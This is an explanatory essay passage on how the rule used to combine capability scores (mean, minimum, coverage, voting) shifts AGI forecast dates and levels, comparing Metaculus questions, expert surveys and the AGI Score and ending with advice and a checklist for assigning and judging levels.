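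Under a coverage rule, which uses the share of domains that reach a threshold score, extrapolating that share gives a different forecast from extrapolating each domain's score first, even without a ceiling on scores. GPT-4 scored 80 or more in one domain and GPT-5 in three, so extrapolating the share adds two domains every 29 months.

| Share of domains at 80 or above | Extending the share | Extending each domain |
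|---|---|---|
| 50% | January 2028 | May 2026 |
| 60% | March 2029 | January 2028 |
| 70% | June 2030 | June 2030 |
| 80% | August 2031 | never |
| 100% | January 2034 | never |

The share changes only when a domain crosses the bar. Extrapolating it doesn't account for reasoning and hearing being close to crossing in 2025, which makes the early dates too late. Nor does it account for the three domains that weren't moving at all, which makes the late dates too optimistic, so the agreement at 70% is a coincidence.

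Extending each domain's line separately uses more of the data, but it assumes that every line shows how fast AI is improving in that domain. A flat line may only mean that the scoring was coarse or that one developer had other priorities. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) note in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts, while Anthropic's models of the time did so far less often. Memory retrieval would probably not have looked flat if the second profile had been Claude's instead of GPT-5's.

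The steep lines for vision and hearing have the opposite problem. Adding image and sound inputs after GPT-4 produced a large one-off gain, and extending the lines straight ahead means assuming that developers can keep repeating it.

Even within vision, the forecast date depends on which test's results the forecaster extrapolates. On part of SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, Khoja and Hiscott report 43.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024 and 70.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. A line through those results reaches the human average in June 2026. On IntPhys 2, where models judge whether events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, so a line through those results might not reach human level for decades.

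### A breakthrough in one flat domain

Progress in memory storage may come in a jump. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, give an 80% chance that some system will earn at least 8 of the 10 points for memory storage by the end of 2028. Suppose the memory storage score jumps from 0 to 80 on the last day of 2028, while the other nine domains stay on their lines until they reach 100 and then stop.

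| Rule, with a bar of 80 | Without the leap | With the leap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | never | end of 2028 |
| Five domains of ten | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Six domains | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| Seven domains | June 2030 | end of 2028 |
| Eight domains | never | June 2030 |
| Nine domains | never | never |
| Every domain (minimum) | never | never |

The breakthrough immediately raises the mean from 73 to 81. A power mean with a low exponent would rise much more, as it did when Fourati raised memory storage to 30. The minimum rises only from 0 to 30 because speed is at 30, so under that rule the breakthrough doesn't bring forward the date for any threshold above 30.

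If speed jumped from 30 to 80, the mean would reach 80 in June 2030, but the minimum would stay at 0 because memory storage would still be at 0.

Under the minimum rule, the date is the latest of the ten domain dates, so a breakthrough matters only if it comes in the slowest domain, and it can bring the date forward only as far as the next slowest domain's date. If a coverage rule requires eight domains, the date is the eighth earliest. Under an average, a point gained in any domain counts the same until that domain reaches its ceiling. A forecaster who expects a memory breakthrough soon should therefore change an average-based date a little and a date based on a strict rule perhaps a lot, depending on which other domains are still behind.

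### When the dates are uncertain

Real forecasters have probabilities for each domain rather than a single date, and the rule determines how to combine them. Suppose someone thinks each of the ten domains has an 80% chance of clearing the bar by the end of 2030. If the domains are independent, the chance that at least seven clear it is 88%. The chance falls to 68% for at least eight, 38% for at least nine, and 11% for all ten.

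But if the domains succeed or fail together, the chance is 80% whether the rule requires seven or ten. So the choice of rule matters much more to people who expect each ability to need its own solution than to people who expect one cause, such as more computing power, to improve everything at once. Khoja and Hiscott lean towards the second view. They write that general progress improves many abilities together, and they wouldn't be surprised if models improved on IntPhys 2 without a special breakthrough.

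Progress in one domain may also speed up progress in the others. Better coding and research skills could help developers fix memory or vision sooner. If so, a forecast that extrapolates each of the ten domains separately would give dates that are too late for the slow ones.

### Forecasts of the AGI Score

Khoja and Hiscott's essay also contains a dated forecast that uses an explicit aggregation rule, the AGI Score. In October 2025, Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper that defines the score, estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When he republished the essay in his newsletter that December, he added that the latest models made him more confident in this forecast.

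Extrapolating the mean from 27 and 57 gives 95 in August 2028, a few months before his median date. But Khoja and Hiscott reached their estimate by considering separately what each weak domain would need. They sort advances into ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and shifts that remake the field. They expect ordinary engineering to be enough for vision, hearing, speed, working memory and hallucination. They think only memory storage needs a breakthrough, and probably only a standard one.

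They therefore reject the assumption that produced all three "nevers" in the illustration. Whether they are right depends mostly on memory. Ren and Khoja give an 80% chance that developers solve memory storage by the end of 2028, and Khoja gives a 50% chance that the total score passes 95 by then. Together, these figures imply that if developers solve memory on time, the chance that the total also passes 95 is at most 63% (0.5 divided by 0.8), so Khoja evidently thinks the other nine domains could still keep the total from passing 95.

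Ren and Khoja's post includes two more forecasts that show how much the target matters:

- They give a 65% chance that by the end of 2027 somebody will have built a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company like a new employee and works independently for weeks. They think this is more likely than not a full year before Khoja's median date for the AGI Score. A remote worker doesn't need to keep a musical beat, and the forecast counts systems that a company uses only internally.
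- They give an 85% chance that hallucination will be more or less a solved problem by the end of 2028, but they count systems that look facts up on the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues treat search as a workaround for poor recall, so this forecast could come true without adding a point to memory retrieval.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have bet on almost the same outcome that Khoja forecast. In December 2025, prices in *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* implied a 30% chance before 2029, compared with Khoja's 50%. Khoja gave an 80% chance by the end of 2030, while the market's figure for that date was between 44% (before 2030) and 60% (before 2032).

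The rule, the domains and the threshold are the same in both forecasts, so most of the gap comes from who is forecasting. The market was small, and Khoja has a stake in the definition, so neither figure deserves much more trust than the other. But some of the gap may come from the market's rules, which require the paper's authors or a credible third party to score the model and announce the result within six months of the model's release. Since nobody is known to have published a score for any model after GPT-5, the market could resolve to No even if a model would have passed.

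### Questions that demand every criterion

The most quoted public forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. It has two long-running questions about general AI. Both apply a minimum rule to four tests, so a single system has to pass all four.

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, opened the easier of the two. An early version of its text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, describes the tests as things a typical college-educated person could easily do:

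- pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human) of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on Winograd-style questions, where common sense is needed to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
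- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its answers to the exam questions. A developer therefore cannot meet the rule by bundling four specialised programs or pooling the best results of two models.

Some of the conditions have little to do with ability. The SAT test allows fewer than ten past exams in the training data, and a language model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more. Taken literally, that limit could exclude a system that does the mathematics perfectly. The early text is looser about evidence, since it accepts a credible statement from the developer in place of a demonstration. It leaves disputes to a vote by the question's author and two experts he chooses, so the resolution date depends partly on how strictly three people read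 the question.

The harder question is about the first "general" system. According to the March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, "at least some humans" must be able to pass each of the four tests. The system must survive a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, average at least 90% on a question set covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and pass a programming test.

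Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* has a copy of what appears to be an older version of the text. That version required 75% accuracy in every subject as well as the 90% average. The newer wording drops the 75% condition, leaving only the average in that one of the four tests. A system could now get every question wrong in 5 of the 57 subjects and still pass with an average of 91%, given perfect scores in the rest. No serious model has a profile like that, so the change probably had little effect on the forecast. But it shows that a question's aggregation rule can change while its title stays the same.

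These are the Metaculus medians, the dates by which forecasters collectively saw a 50% chance:

| Question | Late October 2025 | July 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | October 2027 | August 2028 | September 2027 |
| First general AI | June 2033 | October 2032 | November 2030 |

The forecast date for the harder question moved earlier by almost two years in the three months after July 2026, a period that included the release of GPT-6 Astra. The ranges are also wide. In late October 2026, the middle half of the forecast for that question ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

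A third Metaculus question asks how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence, and the median in October 2026 was 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. Medians from different questions can't strictly be added, and fewer than 400 people answered the third question, compared with 1,900 for the general AI one. But a likely reason for the odd order is the model car requirement. A system could be far better than people at everything intellectual and still fail the general AI question because nobody had connected it to a sufficiently dexterous robot. Under a minimum rule, one unusual item on the list can determine the date.

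Manifold's copy of the harder question shows an expected date of 2036, later than any of the Metaculus medians in the table. An expected date is an average, and a small chance of a very late arrival can make the average years later while hardly affecting the median. Reducing a forecast to a single date therefore also requires choosing a rule, such as the mean or the median.

### One panel, two targets

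Metaculus forecasters are volunteers who choose which questions to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute puts a set of questions to the same panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Comparing the panel's answers to two questions removes most of the differences between forecasters.

In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, the panel forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. When the survey opened, the best AI model could do tasks of about an hour and a half at that success rate. METR, which runs the measurements, added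 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so many of the answers probably came too early to take it into account.

In the same survey, the median expert forecast AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defined AGI as better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The same experts, in the same weeks, gave dates twenty years apart for the AGI and software questions. The AGI question covers far more kinds of work, sets a higher bar, and allows no exceptions, while the software question allows one failure in five. Because the questions differ in all three ways, the survey can't show how much of the twenty years comes from requiring every occupation instead of, say, 80% of them.

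Forecasters also gave the 2050 figure on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and their median probability for that was 80%. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (half of 80%), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. Headlines that put "2050" next to a Metaculus date usually compare a conditional forecast with an unconditional one.

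AI Futures, the forecasting group, dates a series of milestones instead of giving a single date for AGI. Todd's list of them includes an Automated Coder, which could replace the entire software engineering staff of a company trying to build AGI. Later milestones include a system that fully automates AI research and, further on, one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Coding is a cognitive task, so a system at the expert-level milestone would almost certainly be an Automated Coder too, and the date for that milestone can't sensibly be earlier than the date for an Automated Coder.

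The main disagreement is over how much later the date should be. If automated coders and researchers speed up progress on everything else, the last domains could follow within months or a few years. If the remaining weaknesses need slow real-world data or new ideas, the gap could be much longer. Todd gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029, and he thinks fully general AI could follow soon after. He also writes that extending the growth in AI companies' revenue suggests systems able to do "a wide range of jobs" by 2030. That is a much weaker requirement than doing virtually all tasks, so this forecast could be right even if the last domains take another decade.

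### Every task and every occupation

The most surprising gap between two published dates comes from questions that ought to have the same answer. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

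The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The dates should therefore be about the same, but they are 69 years apart. The aggregation rule can't explain the difference, because both milestones have the same performance bar, required share and cost condition.

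One likely cause is that the respondents pictured different tasks. Those asked about occupations began by giving dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and for a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. This makes people think about the hardest case, which sets the level under a minimum rule. People who read "every task" may just picture a typical one, in which case 2047 is a forecast for something like "most tasks". This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment that varies the order of the questions.

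Smaller changes in wording also affect the dates. Some respondents gave the year in which the chance would reach a set level, such as 50%, and others gave the chance by a set year. The second wording tends to produce later dates. The dates also depend on the year of the survey. In the 2022 survey, they were 2060 for every task and 2164 for every occupation.

A later analysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds that people have reported the task figure far more widely than the occupation figure, and argues that publishing two separate results left room for selective interpretation. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, a news article about the same survey of 2,778 researchers, has only the earlier date in its headline.

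The analysis combines the two questions into one estimate. This prevents people from picking the date they prefer, but the result is a compromise between two groups that may have been thinking about different things. The analysis also uses the median across respondents, which reduces the influence of a few people who expect AI to take centuries.

### The dates side by side

| What has to happen | Required share | Bar | Forecast made | 50% date |
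|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Score above 95 (Khoja) | average of ten domains | well-educated adult | October 2025 | end of 2028 |
| AGI Score above 95 (market) | average of ten domains | well-educated adult | December 2025 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Weakly general AI | all of four tests | typical college-educated person | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| First general AI | all of four tests | some people can pass | October 2026 | November 2030 |
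| Eight-hour software tasks | 80% success | work that takes an expert eight hours | April–May 2026 | 2030 |
| AGI, expert panel | every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Every task | all tasks | better and cheaper than workers | 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | all occupations | better and cheaper than workers | 2023 | 2116 |

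Five of the eight forecasts require success on everything listed, yet their dates run from 2027 to 2116, so that requirement alone has little effect on the date. The contents of the list matter more, since four fixed tests are much easier to complete than every occupation in the economy. To tell whether two dates conflict, a forecaster should compare the lists before the required shares.

Only the straight-line illustration changes the aggregation rule while keeping everything else the same. Its date moved from May 2026 to never as the requirement rose from five domains to eight. These pairs of forecasts differ in other ways too, so the published dates can't confirm that the effect is so large in practice. Forecasters may not distinguish "most tasks" from "all tasks" as sharply as the arithmetic requires, and the AI Impacts results suggest that many don't.

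Forecasts also differ partly because they were made at different times. The AI Impacts survey is from 2023, before reasoning models existed, so the gap between its 2047 date and a Metaculus forecast made in late 2026 reflects both different definitions and three years of new information.

The two AI Impacts questions require machines to be cheaper than workers, while the AGI Score and the Metaculus questions have no cost condition. A model can pass a test at a cost that no employer would pay, as some of Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 showed, so a cost condition can delay a forecast date but never bring it forward. The length of the delay is unclear because none of the forecasts in the table was made both with and without the condition.

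## Choosing a rule, testing it and reporting the result

A forecaster can publish several dates and let readers pick a definition, but an employer, buyer or regulator has to make a decision, and that decision usually determines which rule to use. Statisticians who rank countries on innovation or well-being have reached a similar view. According to the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published by the European Commission and the OECD in 2008, there is no objective way to choose weights or a method of combining scores, but an index can still be valid if it suits its purpose and its builders are open about their choices.

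### Matching the rule to the decision

| Decision | Rule that fits | What it gives for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a worker end to end | minimum over the domains the job needs | 0 if the job needs lasting memory |
| Automate part of a job | coverage, weighted by hours | at least 50 in five domains of ten |
| Choose between products | average, weighted by the buyer's use | 57, against 27 for GPT-4 |
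| Guard against serious harm | worst danger grade for any harmful capability | nothing, because the ten domains don't measure danger |

The minimum rule suits judging whether a system can replace a worker, but only when it is limited to the domains the job needs. Suppose an accounts clerk needs knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and memory storage. GPT-5 scores 90, 100, 100 and 0 in these, so its minimum is 0. If a colleague repeats the standing instructions every morning, the system no longer needs memory storage and its minimum rises to 90. But the colleague is then doing part of the work, so the firm has automated some of the job without replacing the clerk.

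For whole sectors, Morris and colleagues suggest combining a floor with peaks. They think a system could replace workers once it is good enough at everything, perhaps at the Competent level, and very good at the skills the sector depends on. They also expect highly jagged systems to work alongside people, who keep the tasks the systems do badly. Smoother systems might have little effect until they become cheaper than workers, and then replace many at once. Nobody has yet tested these hypotheses.

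A system can be useful for partial automation even if its success rate is low. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and checking the system's attempt takes 15 minutes. If the checker catches every failure and redoes the task from scratch, the system saves time on average when it succeeds on more than a quarter of its attempts. That success rate would be far too low for a system working alone.

An average is suitable for choosing between products, because a buyer who uses a system for many things can accept a weakness in one of them. The weights should reflect how the buyer uses the system.

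Safety decisions need another rule, because one dangerous ability can do great harm whatever the other scores are. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top grade in the company's scheme for dangerous capabilities. A general level would not show this. Hacking looks like one of Astra's weaker areas in the table of fourteen tests, where its 42.4 on ExploitGym is its second-lowest score. A coverage rule with a bar of 50 counts that score as a failure. A zero on ExploitGym would have lowered Astra's mean only from 71.6 to 68.6.

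Taking the highest score in the profile wouldn't help either, since Astra's highest is 98.5 on a set of visual puzzles. Evaluators have to grade each harmful capability against its own danger threshold and act on the worst grade. They should also test the model with its safeguards switched off, in case somebody gets round them. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, so this rule will raise some false alarms. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, these are acceptable in a rule meant to trigger protection early but not in one meant to settle a public claim.

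Some dangers come from a combination of traits. Morris and colleagues contrast a model that is very persuasive but often wrong with one that is good at hacking and easy to trick into misuse. They also worry that a system with superhuman coding or science skills but little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the damage. Grading each danger separately can miss these cases, so evaluators should also grade the worrying pairs.

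### Ranking models by vote

Unlike averages, voting rules don't require scores on a common scale, because they use only the models' order on each test. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers a set of such rules and lets users choose one according to their preferences.

Voting has problems of its own, which economists and political scientists study as social choice theory. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for them in published results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. For formal logic, three measures put three older models in these orders:

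| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Shortness of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2nd | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3rd | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two measures out of three, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. A majority vote therefore produces a cycle with no winner. The team found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

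Ranking models by their average place removes the circles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. For one history subject, Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5 until the team added Llama-2, which was less accurate than every model already in the ranking. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on speed, and Claude fell behind GPT-3.5 overall. Adding a model caused such a reversal in 44 subjects.

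The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method can avoid all such problems if it uses only rankings and has to work for every possible set of them. But benchmark rankings aren't arbitrary, and some patterns don't cause these problems. Majority voting works, for example, if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Every subject had this pattern in 1,426 (about 41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that the team checked.

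A level compares a system with a fixed bar, so releasing a new model can't change the level of an old one. But the scores have to mean the same thing in every domain, which is why it matters so much how they are prepared.

### Varying the choices

According to the European Commission's handbook, builders of an index should vary the indicators they include, the errors in the data, the method of putting scores on one scale, the weights, and the aggregation rule. The handbook separates uncertainty analysis, which measures how far the result can move, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the choice that moves it most.

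GPT-5's profile is small enough to do both by hand. The table combines five rules with three defensible versions of the domain list.

| Rule | Ten domains as published | Knowledge, storage and retrieval merged | Memory storage left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 57 | 60 | 63 |
| Geometric mean, zero kept | 0 | 55 | 58 |
| Bar cleared on at least half of the domains | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Bar cleared on at least 80% of the domains | 40 | 40 | 40 |
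| Minimum | 0 | 30 | 30 |

GPT-5 passes in 11 of the 15 cells with a bar of 40, in 8 with a bar of 50 and in 5 with a bar of 60. At a bar of 50, changing the domain list alters the verdict only for the geometric mean, while changing the rule alters it on every list. A single verdict on GPT-5 therefore depends mostly on the choice of rule.

Weights still matter here, though less. If we draw the ten weights at random, with every combination equally likely, GPT-5's average falls between about 39 and 75 in 95% of draws. It is above 50 in about three-quarters of all draws.

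Comparisons between models can be far more secure than the levels assigned to them. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights and none of these rules can put GPT-4 ahead. Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 on thirteen of the fourteen tests and loses on Humanity's Last Exam. If the other thirteen share the remaining weight equally, that exam would need about 44% of the total weight, up from 7% now, for Fable 5.1 to draw level. Reporting this threshold is more useful than calling the ranking "robust".

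Real indices show the same pattern. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) reports that its country rankings depend on the weights, the structure of the index and the choice between arithmetic and geometric averages, with the largest effects in the middle of the table. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) gives a more extreme example. A country with high income and almost no environmental performance ranked first of ten under a method that derives weights from statistical correlations. Most of the other methods ranked it between eighth and tenth, and one with a veto threshold excluded it.

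The range shouldn't include every possible rule, because it would then always span the whole scale. The decision determines the rule, and the evaluator then varies every other choice that a reasonable person might have made differently. Across the table's three lists, GPT-5 gets 0 to 30 for replacing a worker and 57 to 63 for comparing products. Reporting both ranges is more honest and much more useful than reporting a single range of 0 to 63.

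### How levels are gamed and misread

A developer who wants a better level can change the system, the tests or the rule. Four tactics leave signs that an outsider can check.

| Manoeuvre | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Adding easy domains | the total rises but scores in the old domains don't | recalculate on the old list |
| Training on the weakest test | one score jumps and scores on similar tests don't | reword the questions or write new ones |
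| Picking the harness | rivals ran in a different set-up | ask for the result in a neutral set-up |
| Changing the rule after the result | the definition is newer than the score | apply the old rule as well |

Adding two domains with full marks would raise GPT-5's mean from 57 to 64 but leave its minimum at 0. The choice of harness can matter far more. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

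Training on the test is the hardest of these to detect, because companies rarely publish their training data. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to reword the questions or use similar ones. They also treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for success on the task, so that better tests can replace old ones without changing the definition.

How much a developer gains by cheating depends on the rule. Full marks on three tests (memory storage, speed and working memory) would raise GPT-5's ordinary mean to 80. Reaching 80 would take five rigged tests under a rule that requires 80 in eight domains, and seven under the minimum rule. But rigging one test is enough to raise the minimum from 0 to 30, so a developer with a single very low score gains a lot by rigging that test.

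*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model at the top of a leaderboard. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks and results for 4,507 models, the median model needed 13 tasks under an ordinary mean and 12 under majority voting. It needed 22 under the average win rate, the share of rivals that a model beats on each task. On MMLU, with 22 models, the figures were 16 subjects for the mean and 44.5 for the win rate. The calculation assumes that training on a test takes a model to first place on it, which favours the developer. Although the win rate was the hardest of these rules to rig, it gives the same order as ranking models by average place (if there are no ties), so adding a new model can change the order of the existing ones.

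Changing a rule can be legitimate. The designers of the ARC-AGI puzzles replaced their first set with a harder one, but they announced the change, explained it and applied it only to later results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats this as good governance but still marks the benchmark down for stability, because scores on the two versions can't be compared directly.

People can also misread an honestly reported level. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a system's strongest abilities may overestimate its weakest ones and trust it with tasks it does badly. A system can also be human-level on average with a mix of abilities that no person has. A low general level doesn't guarantee that a system is safe, as the Critical rating shows.

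### What to publish

The OECD publishes nine separate five-level scales of AI capability and doesn't combine them. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. The scales are a beta version, and the systems rated on them are now old. The OECD rated the best language models of the time at about level 3 for language and ChatGPT 4o at level 2 for social interaction.

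Reporting each scale separately avoids an overall aggregation rule, but each scale still has one inside it. The social scale covers seven dimensions, including embodiment, memory and emotional skills. ChatGPT 4o reaches level 2 with a strong social memory and no body, and Sony's robot dog AIBO reaches the same level with a body and weak social problem solving. In problem solving, the OECD rated language models separately on two aspects, at level 3 for handling problems in everyday language and closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they can solve.

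Averaging the nine levels into one overall level assumes that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Different teams wrote the scales, so a level 3 may not mean the same thing on each. A minimum or coverage rule doesn't need equal steps, but it does need levels that match across scales.

Morris and colleagues favour a profile measured against people, with the jaggedness index beside it, and suggest that developers include both in the information they publish about their models. Hendrycks and colleagues advise publishing a total with the profile, which suits most readers better because they will want a total and will calculate one themselves if they don't get it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposal for grading how independently AI systems can work, usefully adds that evaluators should show raw results before converting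 them, keep the end points of the scale fixed for a stated period, and give the spread of results as well as the average.

None of this helps if the definition behind the level is too vague to apply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* grades definitions of AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could run a test and agree on the outcome
- whether the definition demands breadth, over a list of domains fixed before anyone sees the results or through transfer to unfamiliar tasks
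- whether it states if the system has to set its own goals
- whether it names a precise standard or comparison group
- whether the rule gives comparable results over time, with changes that apply only to future results

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, how outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. The audit has no score, and the five grades have no total, because a total would hide the disagreements they are meant to show.

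OpenAI's charter definition gets "partial" on all five questions. Google DeepMind's levels get "high" for breadth and for their position on autonomy, and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gets "high" for testability, breadth and comparison group. Its testability grade looks generous, since people grade the tasks by hand and may disagree. One researcher chose the definitions and assigned all the grades, and nobody has checked whether others would give the same grades. The questions are worth asking even if the grades are unreliable.

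### The case for one number

Many people who use levels will find ranges and profiles frustrating. The European Commission's handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators" and "non-aggregators". Aggregators think a single summary figure can capture something real, and that journalists and policymakers won't pay attention without one. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of separate indicators, because they consider the weights arbitrary. The aggregators' case is strong in law and contracts. A duty to report a model either applies or it doesn't, so a court can't enforce a duty that depends on a rating of "Emerging to Competent, depending on the rule".

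The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is the best-known attempt to make a contract depend on AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reconstructs the terms from public sources and finds that in 2019 they let OpenAI determine when it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, while Microsoft's exclusive rights would still last until AGI. In April 2026 they made the licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. The companies didn't explain why, so the change doesn't prove that the clause was unworkable, but it does show that a single verdict wasn't a stable basis for the deal, even for two companies that could renegotiate whenever they both wanted to. A government that adopts somebody else's threshold can't renegotiate it in this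 way.

A contract can also use a number that is easy to check but measures something other than capability. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow products such as the iPhone also earn billions.

Each decision needs one answer, as the aggregators say, but different decisions can have different answers. A law on dangerous models can set one threshold for hacking and another for biology, and a law on employment can set a third. Hendrycks and colleagues already separate AGI from "Pandemic AI", "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Replacement AI", any of which could arrive before or after AGI. Where a contract does need a single general level, the parties can agree on the rule, the tests and an independent judge before anybody knows the result.

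### A checklist

For someone assigning a level:

1. Write down the decision that the level will inform, and choose the rule to fit it.
2. Fix the domains, weights, bar, required share and comparison group before seeing the scores, and date the document.
3. Test the system that people will actually use. If the question is danger, test it without safeguards too.
4. Test the weakest domain again with new questions.
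5. Recalculate with other defensible choices, and give the range of levels and the choice that moves it most.
6. Publish the whole profile, and list the domains that nobody tested.

For someone judging a level that others assigned:

1. Find the rule and its date. If there is no rule, the level is an opinion.
2. Find out who wrote the rule, who graded the system and who gains from the result.
3. Look for the signs of gaming in the table above.
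4. Recalculate the level from the profile with the rule that fits your own decision.
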